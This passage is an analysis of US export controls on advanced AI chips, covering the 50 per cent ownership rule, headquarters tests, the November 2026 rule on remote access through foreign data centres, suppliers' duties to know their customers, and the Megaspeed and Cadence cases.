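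The Affiliates Rule does not automatically restrict a customer if a listed developer holds 49 per cent of it and appoints the whole board. When BIS issued the rule, it said that a significant minority stake or overlapping boards would be a red flag. A supplier can resolve a red flag by making inquiries and then go ahead with the sale, but inquiries cannot remove the restrictions that a 50 per cent stake triggers.

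OFAC's 50 per cent rule also concerns ownership alone, although the 2014 guidance notes that some sanctions programmes, such as those for Cuba and Sudan, also covered companies on the basis of control. But in recent enforcement, OFAC has gone well beyond counting shares. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes several cases involving the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov, whom OFAC put on its blocking list in April 2018.

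GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, kept managing an investment for Kerimov after that date. It had a legal opinion that the company making the investment was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC replied that GVA's senior managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov still had an interest. In June 2025, OFAC announced a $216 million penalty. The investment had been worth $20 million, according to King & Spalding's *Recent OFAC and DOJ Activity Signals Potential New Era*.

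IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, had similar legal advice, as well as written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions. It settled for $11.5 million because OFAC found that its executives knew where the money came from.

OFAC's March 2026 guidance on sham transactions lists warning signs that include transfers to relatives or close associates, sales on terms no independent buyer would get, and transfers made close to the date of a listing. Sugon sold its stake in Suma one month after its own listing, and the buyer was a firm represented by a senior Sugon executive. That sale would match at least two of the warning signs.

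King & Spalding interprets these developments as a move from ownership towards control. That fairly describes how OFAC now investigates, but the legal basis has changed less than this suggests. OFAC's sanctions block any interest a listed person has in property, and the 50 per cent rule is one way of establishing such an interest. In the Kerimov cases, OFAC established an interest by other means.

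BIS cannot simply borrow this reasoning. According to the Federal Register text, the export regulations are concerned with the diversion of goods, and BIS removed the references to property when it adapted OFAC's guidance. It is therefore not enough that a developer on the Entity List has a hidden interest in a customer. BIS would have to show either that the goods were really for the developer or, once the rule is back in force, that the interest amounts to half the customer's shares.

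### Selling down to 49 per cent

The 50 per cent rule gives a sanctioned owner a reason to cut its stake in an affiliate to 49 per cent. If the affiliate is not itself listed, the rule then stops applying without any approval from OFAC. A listed company has to ask OFAC to remove it from the list, and OFAC has sometimes demanded more than a smaller stake. According to LexBlog's *Sanctions Compliance Beyond the 50% Rule*, the Russian energy and metals group En+ came off the blocking list only after its main shareholder had given up control as well as shares.

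There appears to be no published count of how often owners do this. The evidence consists of individual cases, most of them found because an investigator was already interested in the owner. A proper study would compare listed parties' stakes before and after listing to see whether an unusual number end up just under 50 per cent. It would still miss owners who transferred their shares to a nominee, because their recorded stake would be zero.

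### Headquarters and the ultimate parent

A company's headquarters is where its senior managers run it. This can be far from its place of registration, which may be only an address on a form.

A developer cannot avoid the headquarters control on advanced chips by registering a company abroad, because the control also depends on where the company's ultimate parent is headquartered. If Marlstone, the invented developer in a D:5 country, registers a wholly owned company in Ireland with Irish directors, that company still needs a licence, whether or not BIS has listed Marlstone. The supplier only needs to know the country where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so it does not have to check every shareholder against a list. The same wording determines which customers of a foreign data centre can create a licence requirement for its chips.

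Because the test is simple, the control applies to every company from the countries concerned, including those that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. It also covers only certain goods, whereas an Entity List entry can cover everything subject to the export regulations.

The next table compares the tests, assuming that each is in force and that the supplier knows all the facts. In most of the cases, BIS has listed Marlstone.

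| Case | 50 per cent rule | Control test | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlstone registers a wholly owned company abroad | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Marlstone keeps 49% of a foreign company and appoints its board | Not restricted | Restricted | Restricted if Marlstone still counts as its parent |
| Marlstone has no shares in a foreign company but directs it by contract | Not restricted | Restricted | Not restricted, unless the managers work from a D:5 country |
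| Marlstone's founders leave, move abroad and own a new company themselves | Not restricted | Not restricted, unless Marlstone still directs them | Not restricted |
| An unlisted developer in a D:5 country opens a foreign subsidiary | Not restricted | Not restricted | Restricted |
| A developer that its own government has restricted starts again at home under the same owner | Restricted, if that government has such a rule | Restricted, if that government has such a rule | No use |

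A headquarters test doesn't help when a national regulator has ordered a domestic developer to stop training large models. The test can only separate one country's companies from another's, and the developer's successor has its headquarters in the same country as its innocent competitors.

The relocated founders are the most serious gap because every test misses them. If Osier Data's managers really do live and work outside D:5, its headquarters are outside too. A founder who owns the shares personally does not give Osier an ultimate parent in her home country, because only a company can be a parent. A control test would cover Osier only if Marlstone influenced its decisions, and Marlstone may have no such influence if the founders have left for good.

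The location of a headquarters can also be unclear. Osier might have its registered office and chief executive in one country while most of its engineers, and the people who direct them, stay in Marlstone's home city. A supplier who sees only the contract and the invoice address would have little reason to doubt that Osier is based where it is registered.

BIS could narrow the gap by listing the founders themselves. The Entity List can include individuals, and the Affiliates Rule extends to companies that listed individuals own. If two listed founders held 30 and 25 per cent of Osier, the rule would cover it.

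But the coverage might not last. If Osier then held an ordinary funding round and issued outside investors new shares amounting to 20 per cent of the enlarged company, the founders' combined stake would fall from 55 to 44 per cent, and the rule would no longer cover Osier. The objection to penalising people for a past job is also stronger when BIS lists them by name.

A milder measure, Red Flag 24, already applies when a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, particularly if the supplier used to sell similar items to the listed company. It is the only one of these rules that directly concerns people, and it does not by itself restrict anyone.

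### Objections to the 50 per cent rule

Exporters complain first about the work of investigating who owns their customers, a duty that ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls "eye-popping". BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications and 35 extra exemption requests a year. At its estimates of 29.4 minutes per application and 15 hours per request, these would take about 645 hours a year across the whole economy.

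The figure understates the work because it covers only the forms. Most of the work would be checking customers who turn out not to need a licence, and BIS did not estimate that.

BIS replies that exporters should already be doing these checks for OFAC. This is a good answer for a large American company with a sanctions department, but less convincing for a Malaysian distributor that resells American servers. OFAC's rules apply mainly to US persons, while the export regulations apply to the goods wherever they go, so the distributor may never have had to trace a customer's shareholders.

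Another objection is that the facts may be impossible to find, because even an open register may not contain the numbers needed for the calculation. According to *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021), companies must report anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of their shares to the United Kingdom's register of people with significant control, which gives the holding as a range, such as 25 to 50 per cent. If one listed party held 30 per cent of a British company and another held 20, a supplier would find the larger holder in the lowest range and would not find the smaller one. The company would be covered because together they hold 50 per cent, but the supplier could not tell that from the register.

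The supplier would still be liable, because BIS applies the rule on a strict liability basis. A sale without a licence is a violation even if the seller did not know who owned the buyer, and that ignorance affects only the size of the penalty. Punishing a seller for a fact it could not have discovered seems unfair, and BIS concedes that little information may be available when a listed owner is a private company.

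Better data can help with part of this. *Down the ownership chain* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the database provider OpenSanctions gave a separate label to companies that a sanctioned party owns through a chain. These companies had previously shared a tag with parties such as the employer or spouse of someone on a list, and customers' software can now tell the two groups apart. The new label saves a supplier from working through the chain by hand, but it cannot reveal a shareholding that nobody has disclosed.

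The rule also covers some companies that pose little risk. A factory owned equally by a listed company and an American one is restricted, even though the American partner can veto anything the listed partner proposes. So is a company in which two listed investors each hold 25 per cent, even if they have never dealt with each other. BIS recognised the problem for joint ventures and, when the rule took effect, issued a temporary licence allowing sales to many ventures with partners from the United States and friendly countries. The licence was due to last about two months, after which a venture would have had to seek an exemption. That is a weak safeguard because a single member of the committee can block an exemption. A permanent exception for ventures that an unlisted partner demonstrably controls would be better.

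Others object that the rule covers too little. BIS could lower the threshold to 25 per cent, which would have covered Suma while Sugon still held 30 per cent of it. But suppliers would then have to trace the shareholders of many more customers, and owners would have a reason to keep their stakes just below 25 per cent. A broad control test would remove that incentive, but suppliers cannot easily tell from outside who controls a company.

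On balance the rule seems worth restoring, because it would make evasion harder for a listed company. At present the company can put an unlisted affiliate in its place for little more than a registration fee. Under the rule it would have to let outsiders own more than half of the affiliate or conceal its stake. Concealment usually means lying to a supplier, which is much easier to prosecute than a lawful reorganisation. Founders who leave to start their own company would face neither obstacle, because their old employer never owned shares in it.

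## Renting computing power through foreign data centres

BIS wrote its ownership and headquarters tests for companies that receive goods. A developer that rents computing time does not receive goods, and from 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover such services. A rule that took effect in November 2026 changes this for large tenants, which gives them a new reason to rent through somebody else.

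### Why BIS treated renting differently

The export regulations control the movement of items, but chips rented remotely stay where they are. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud services, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

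That accurately describes what crosses the border, but it became a problem once the United States started restricting chips because of the computing they can do.

BIS began to qualify its position in May 2025. In a policy statement summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), it warned suppliers about cloud providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Supplying chips for that purpose was a red flag, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement did not ban the rentals. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) took BIS's announcements that month to mean that no American export control would restrict cloud rental once the agency withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that rule, a worldwide licensing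 scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

BIS was stricter about chips going to China itself. Licence conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required the Chinese recipient to screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access, for example by listed parties.

### Whom the November 2026 rule binds

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue it.

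Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", where others write AI. In the same rule, BIS applies the term to tools that recommend products to online shoppers, so it does not refer only to especially capable systems.

The central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power "to or for" companies covered by the headquarters test, such as Marlstone ("covered companies"). "Knows" has a broad meaning, and a supplier that cannot get enough information about the data centre's customers is presumed to know.

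The companies that supply or hold the chips, rather than the tenant, must get the licence. WilmerHale notes that this duty extends to data centre operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that operators headquartered in the United States are not exempt for their foreign sites.

The rule still applies after the chips have arrived. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which needs its own licence. For example, if a Malaysian data centre has rented its chips to local banks for two years and then lets Marlstone rent more than the threshold amount, it needs a licence, even though nobody has moved or sold the chips. So that operators know this, any supplier that delivers chips without a licence must send the recipient a written notice of the restriction, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

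The word "for" extends the rule to intermediaries. In the preamble, BIS explains that the rule covers computing rented to a customer outside the D:5 countries if that customer is training models for a covered company, taking part in the training, or providing models to that company.

This is the part of the rule most likely to affect a successor. Suppose that Osier Data, the company founded by Marlstone's former managers, really is run from outside the D:5 countries. The rule would apply if Osier rented chips to train a model for Marlstone, but not if it used the same chips to build models that it sold elsewhere. The operator would see much the same activity on its machines in both cases, so it would have to learn from Osier or someone else who the model was for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts to get this kind of information about their customers' customers.

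"Providing" models is also vague. It could mean giving a customer a copy of a model or answering the customer's requests through an API. If API access counts, a foreign AI company with thousands of customers might bring its rented chips under the rule by accepting one customer in Shanghai, and it is unclear how much of its capacity would then count as computing "for" that customer.

The rule exempts computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The exemption should help Chinese shopping and social media companies that serve customers from foreign data centres. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the operator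 knows what its tenant is doing. Anyone relying on the exemption must report to BIS the covered company's name, the amount of computing provided and the checks performed, which at least gives the agency a record of who is renting.

### How much is 12 million units?

The rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

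Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758. A covered company can therefore rent up to 757 H100s at a data centre without triggering the requirement, if no other covered company's use counts towards the total. The next table applies the same calculation to other hardware, using TPP figures from the National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Most units within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
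| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 222 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 3 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million each year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. But that figure limited yearly purchases, while the new threshold limits the capacity a data centre makes available.

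A small tenant can still do a lot of computing within the limit, because the threshold caps speed, measured in TPP, regardless of how long the rental lasts. In a year, 757 H100s provide about 6.6 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 8,000 would provide in about five weeks. The smaller cluster would be poorly suited to training the largest models, which need a lot of memory and have to be finished before competitors overtake them. It would be adequate for training smaller models, distillation, or running a finished model for paying customers.

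### Splitting the demand

The threshold gives a developer a reason to divide its rentals. Suppose Marlstone wants 1,200 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 19 million. The table assumes that the data centres are outside the United States and have no other covered tenants, and that their operators know all the facts.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
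| Marlstone rents all 1,200 at one site | 19 million | Yes |
| Marlstone rents 600 at each of two linked sites | 19 million | Yes |
| Marlstone rents 600 at each of two unconnected sites | 9.5 million at each | No |
| Two successors, both run from Marlstone's home city, each rent 600 at one site | 19 million if their use is added together, otherwise 9.5 million each | Unclear |
| Osier, run and owned from outside the D:5 countries, rents all 1,200 for its own models | None | No |
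| Osier rents all 1,200 to train a model for Marlstone | 19 million | Yes |

Sites are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". This definition stops an operator from dividing one large cloud into several small ones on paper, but it does not stop a developer from renting 757 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. This is because the threshold applies to what a data centre provides, and nobody has to add up what the developer receives.

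Training a single model across ten unconnected sites is much harder than on one cluster, but separate experiments, or copies of a finished model, can run almost anywhere. If the developer connected the sites with its own software, BIS might argue that they had become linked, since the definition includes digital connections. But each operator would know only about its own part. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest, so some may end up building the unconnected pools that make splitting possible.

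BIS has not said whether an operator must combine the computing used by separate restricted customers, such as two successors at one site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds no clear answer in the rule. The rule refers to computing provided to "companies", in the plural, which suggests that the operator must combine it. If not, Marlstone could gain another 757 chips at the same site every time it registered a new company.

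Adding all covered tenants together would also spare the operator from having to decide whether two tenants are really the same developer, which is the hardest question. It would only need to know that each belongs to the covered group. The burden would fall on unrelated small customers. Sixteen Chinese start-ups with 50 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, and the operator would have to get a licence or turn one of them away. That burden seems justified, given how cheap it is to register a company, though BIS might then need to raise the threshold.

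Neither reading helps with Osier in the fifth row, where the founders have really moved abroad. But the customer checks that suppliers must obtain from a data centre have to cover control as well as ownership, and Holland & Knight thinks this widens the meaning of "ultimate parent". In that case, the rules might cover Osier if a company in Marlstone's home city secretly directed it. If the founders direct it themselves, Osier can rent as much computing power as it likes.

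### Data centres that already serve covered companies

The rule also applies to existing services. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not defined "significant volume" for this purpose, but WilmerHale assumes it means the 12 million threshold.

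In guidance released on 1 December, BIS confirmed the deadline for some operators and said it would consider requests case by case, according to VOA. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists questions the rule leaves open, including which factors BIS will weigh and what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence by the deadline.

The threat of future restrictions may be more effective than a fine. An operator in Johor may have little to fear from an American court, but it will probably want the next generation of Nvidia chips. The same rule now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Most other operators in those five countries will have to deal with BIS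 whenever they expand, and the agency can ask about their tenants then.

BIS has also said it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions. Without such pressure, data centres might move to a country outside the five.

### Data centres inside the United States

Because the rule covers only foreign data centres, one in Malaysia would need a licence to rent 758 chips to a covered company, while one in Virginia would need no licence under the rule to rent it 10,000. One argument for treating the two differently is that American authorities can more easily demand records from a domestic operator and take it to court than a foreign one. But those powers are of little use if the operator never found out who its tenant was.

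In January 2024, BIS proposed a remedy that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain training of AI models, according to lawyers from the firm Davis Wright Tremaine on an NYU blog. The proposal would not have made anyone a restricted party, but the records could have helped identify successors by showing that the same people were behind a new customer and a closed account. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version, so what American providers ask foreign customers depends largely on sanctions law and the providers' own policies.

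Congress has considered a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, with separate licences and penalties for remote access. Because the bill treats remote access as a distinct activity, it could support controls on chips that have never left the United States.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

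### Can BIS do this without a new law?

The main argument against the rule is that Congress has not passed a statute giving BIS this power. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, and that Congress has described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers. It is awkward for an agency to issue a rule using a power it asked Congress for and did not get. Critics can also cite the advice of 2009 and 2014, on which cloud companies have built their compliance systems.

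According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls. BIS reasons that if a company in China may not receive advanced chips, it should not be able to use large numbers of the same chips remotely.

That is a policy argument, and a court would want a legal one. BIS's best legal argument is probably that section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips, depending on how someone will use them, rather than a licence to provide a service. BIS has long controlled goods in this way, and its definition of an in-country transfer already included a change of end use. On this view, the old advice remains correct for cloud computing in general, and the new rule adds a condition to the sale of certain chips.

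The argument works well for new shipments. It is weaker for chips already installed, where only the user changes. It is weakest for the February deadline, because a data centre that keeps serving the same Chinese tenant with the same chips has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS could answer that it is only warning operators about future shipments, which it clearly may restrict, but then the phrase "must obtain a licence" is misleading.

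### Did an older rule already cover some rentals?

BIS also maintains that some of these rentals needed a licence before November 2026. It relies on the headquarters control it announced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), now section 744.23(a)(3). This control covers chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Most readers took this to mean shipments to such a company or its foreign offices.

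In the preamble to the new rule, BIS writes that the control "has never been limited" to those shipments. It also covers chips exported on a covered company's behalf, which includes two situations:

- The covered company bought the chips, directly or through someone else.
- The covered company was the data centre's only or main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total computing.

The older control's main-user test has no minimum size, so it covers different rentals from the new control. A covered company that rents 60 of a data centre's 100 chips is the main user under the older control, even though it is far below the new threshold. One that rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre of 10,000 is over the new threshold but uses only a tenth of the site. Successors can also avoid the older control by splitting their rentals. If two of them each rent 40 per cent of a data centre, neither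 is the main user unless BIS can show that one company is behind both.

BIS's reading has some merit. "For" is broader than "to", and when a company builds a data centre around one Chinese tenant, the tenant has arguably obtained the chips through a buyer. The argument is stronger if the tenant paid for the chips.

But it is hard to read a 50 per cent figure into the word "for", and BIS's conduct also counts against that reading. In May 2025 BIS described training models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons and military intelligence. If the main tenant's use had already required a licence, that would have been an obvious time to say so. Exporters were also unsure whether the control was still in force, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most advanced chips to another section in January 2025 and BIS then declined to enforce that rule, according to Mondaq's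 *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review treats them as a surprise to the industry. BIS's reading seems reasonable for future cases, and for past cases where a covered company secretly paid for the chips. But it would be unfair to punish an operator for an ordinary rental that BIS's published advice appeared to allow.

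BIS nevertheless advises companies that violated the older control to disclose the violation voluntarily. This puts some operators in a difficult position before February. To keep a large Chinese tenant, an operator must apply for a licence and describe the service. If that tenant has been using more than half of the data centre, the application may also be evidence that the original shipment of chips was unlawful.

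## What suppliers are required to find out about their customers

The new control on chips for foreign data centres applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use them. US export law defines knowledge more broadly than certainty and requires suppliers to ask questions when something about an order looks wrong. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid the control by never asking who the users were.

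### What counts as knowing

Under the export regulations, a supplier knows a fact if it is sure or practically sure of it, or if it is aware of a "high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness from the supplier's "conscious disregard" of known facts or from a deliberate effort to avoid learning facts, according to the definition BIS quoted in a 2004 proposal to amend it.

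The standard targets wilful blindness. NYU Compliance & Enforcement notes that it has been in the export regulations since 1996, and since 1988 in the US law against foreign bribery, where it is used against companies that pay bribes through agents. A company that pays an agent a huge unexplained fee cannot escape liability by not asking what the money is for. A chip seller is in much the same position if it sells to a buyer that obviously cannot use the chips itself.

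Nobody has put a number on "high probability". The 2004 proposal would have lowered the standard to "more likely than not", judged by what a reasonable person would conclude, but BIS kept the old wording. If the evidence made it 60 per cent likely that Osier Data was buying for Marlstone, a seller would have had knowledge under the proposal but may not under the current wording.

BIS applies strict liability to sales to listed parties, so a supplier can be liable even if it did not know the buyer was listed. Lack of knowledge protects a supplier only under rules that require knowledge for a violation, such as the remote access rule.

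### How a red flag creates a duty to ask

A supplier's duty to inquire begins well before a violation seems highly probable. If nothing looks unusual, BIS lets an exporter rely on what the customer tells it, unless a particular rule requires more. Once there is a red flag, the exporter can no longer rely on the customer's word alone and must investigate and reconsider the whole transaction. If the answers explain the red flag, it can go ahead. Otherwise it should drop the sale or disclose the facts to BIS, for instance by applying for a licence. An exporter that sells anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

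In one of BIS's examples, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, a buyer offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination.

An exporter cannot avoid red flags by shutting out information. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. One employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's.

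BIS first described successor entities in its red flags in December 2024. Its guidance, as updated that November, ended at Red Flag 19, and a December rule added eight more, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The additions include Red Flag 24, on shared managers and technical leaders, and Red Flag 25, which applies when a new customer asks for a product or service that the supplier designed or modified for a customer now on the Entity List. BIS is concerned that the new customer may have taken over the listed company's operations.

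Red Flag 25 is a good test because it depends on what the customer needs, which is harder to disguise than a name. It suits companies that adapt machines or software to each buyer. It is less useful to a seller of AI chips, since H100s are identical. A cloud company might notice that Osier wanted the same unusual arrangement of servers it had once built for Marlstone, but an ordinary rental would have no such distinctive feature to recognize. Both red flags also concern only the Entity List, so a developer barred under a supplier's own terms could return without raising either.

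BIS issued separate guidance on AI chips in May 2025. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warned that companies that did not update their policies to match it could face heavier penalties. The guidance drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. The November 2026 threshold is much lower, since the 757 chips that a covered company may rent without triggering the rule draw about one megawatt. This estimate assumes roughly 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server.

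### Checking the customer's customers

Under the November 2026 rule, a company selling advanced chips to a foreign data centre is expected to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, even if nothing looks suspicious. The seller must keep records of those checks and be able to give the information to BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

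A seller that cannot get enough information can rebut the presumption of knowledge, but it must do so before shipping.

The presumption treats an operator that a contract or privacy law bars from sharing its customers' details the same as one with something to hide. BIS had a reason to be strict, since any operator that secretly served Marlstone could otherwise cite a contract to avoid disclosing it. An independent auditor might satisfy both BIS and the operators by reading the customer files and reporting only whether any customer had links to a covered country, if BIS would accept that.

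The checks must establish whether each customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or by a company whose ultimate parent is there. This is broader than the licence requirement. If one of Osier's founders lives in Marlstone's home city and owns Osier personally, she does not count as an ultimate parent, but a proper check should find her because she is located in a D:5 country.

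Lawyers differ on which companies the licence requirement itself covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as covering companies that people in those countries own or control. On that reading Osier would be covered, which would close much of the gap left by founders who hold their shares personally. The wording quoted by the National Law Review favours a narrower reading, in which coverage depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The seller would then learn about the founder but could still ship, unless the inquiry showed that she really ran Osier from her home city.

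### Where information is lost

A chip can pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Suppose a chip maker sells to a server maker, which sells servers to a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre rents the servers to a reseller, which rents them to Osier, and Osier uses them to train a model for Marlstone.

| Company | What it normally knows | What it must learn from others |
|---|---|---|
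| Chip maker | The server maker and the number of chips | Which data centre will receive the servers, and who will use them |
| Server maker | The data centre, the delivery address and the number of servers | Who the data centre's customers are and who controls them |
| Data centre | The reseller and how much computing it uses | Who the reseller's customers are |
| Reseller | Osier's contact and payment details | Who controls Osier and whom the model is for |
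| Osier | All of this that matters | Nothing |

Only Osier knows for certain that the model is for Marlstone, and it has a strong incentive not to disclose this. Each company further up the supply chain relies on the one below it to have asked the right question.

Resellers are probably the weakest point in these checks. A data centre can truthfully say it has checked its customer, a reseller with local owners and a local headquarters. But the rule also covers indirect access, so the data centre needs to know whom the reseller serves. The reseller will not want to share its customer list with a company that could offer those customers a better price. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking separately who signs the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. That is sensible, but a reseller may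 know only who signed the contract.

Distributors cause a similar problem earlier in the chain. Under Red Flag 21, a seller must stop and inquire if it cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods, as when a distributor with no factory orders equipment for making chips. BIS considers this inquiry especially important for AI chips and supercomputers, because their sellers would normally know the final user.

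BIS faced the same difficulty in chip manufacturing. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may be unable to track a chip once another company packages it, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file. BIS (2025) responded by relying more on facts that manufacturers can verify, such as the number of transistors. Data centres have no comparable measurement for establishing whom a tenant works for.

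Information also goes out of date. The rule depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, so a customer list that was accurate in January does not cover a tenant who arrives in June. The seller's written notice must tell the data centre to follow BIS's customer guidance after delivery. In practice, an operator that keeps expanding will have to answer the questions again with each order, but one that has bought all the chips it needs may not hear from the seller again.

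### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, illustrates what a supplier could have learned from public information. It was incorporated in 2015 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm, and took its present name in 2023. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, dates Megaspeed's creation to 2023, as would someone who searched only for the new name. The older record is more informative because it connects the buyer to a Chinese parent.

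Shilov, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reported that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and that 7Road had state investors. Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang, was little known in the AI and hardware industries.

These facts raised at least two red flags. The buyer had little background for an order of that size, and a cloud company's chips are always for somebody else's use. But the facts did not show that the sales were illegal. That depended mainly on whether 7Road, or another company based in China, was still Megaspeed's ultimate parent after 2023. If so, the headquarters control applied. Otherwise, an unlisted Singapore company could generally buy the chips. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

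The Commerce and Justice Departments stated in November 2026 that Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after finding suspicious activity linked to a possible diversion of chips. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The two departments have not disclosed any charges.

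Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and lawful and that Huang left in August 2025, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. The government describes her as a former chief executive, chairperson and "one of its key controllers". Its investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

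The police warning is directly relevant to customer checks because suppliers request the same kind of information in their questionnaires. Indonesian police found empty server racks when they raided a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to Head Topics, but this physical evidence is less clear. Someone may have moved the servers, or they may never have been installed.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List about 17 months after Nvidia put it on its own list. Nvidia's list bound only Nvidia, so in the meantime a server maker or distributor that searched the official lists would not have found Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The government may have had good reasons to keep a criminal investigation quiet, but for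 at least part of those 17 months it knew more than suppliers did, and it could have warned the main sellers privately with "is informed" letters.

### Cadence and the university's other name

Nobody has proved what Megaspeed's suppliers knew. The case of Cadence Design Systems, a California maker of chip-design software and hardware, is clearer because the supplier agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls.

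According to the Justice Department's announcement, Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in February 2015. The sales listed the customer as Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the university. The department also said Cadence had transferred technology without a licence to Phytium, a chip company closely linked to the university.

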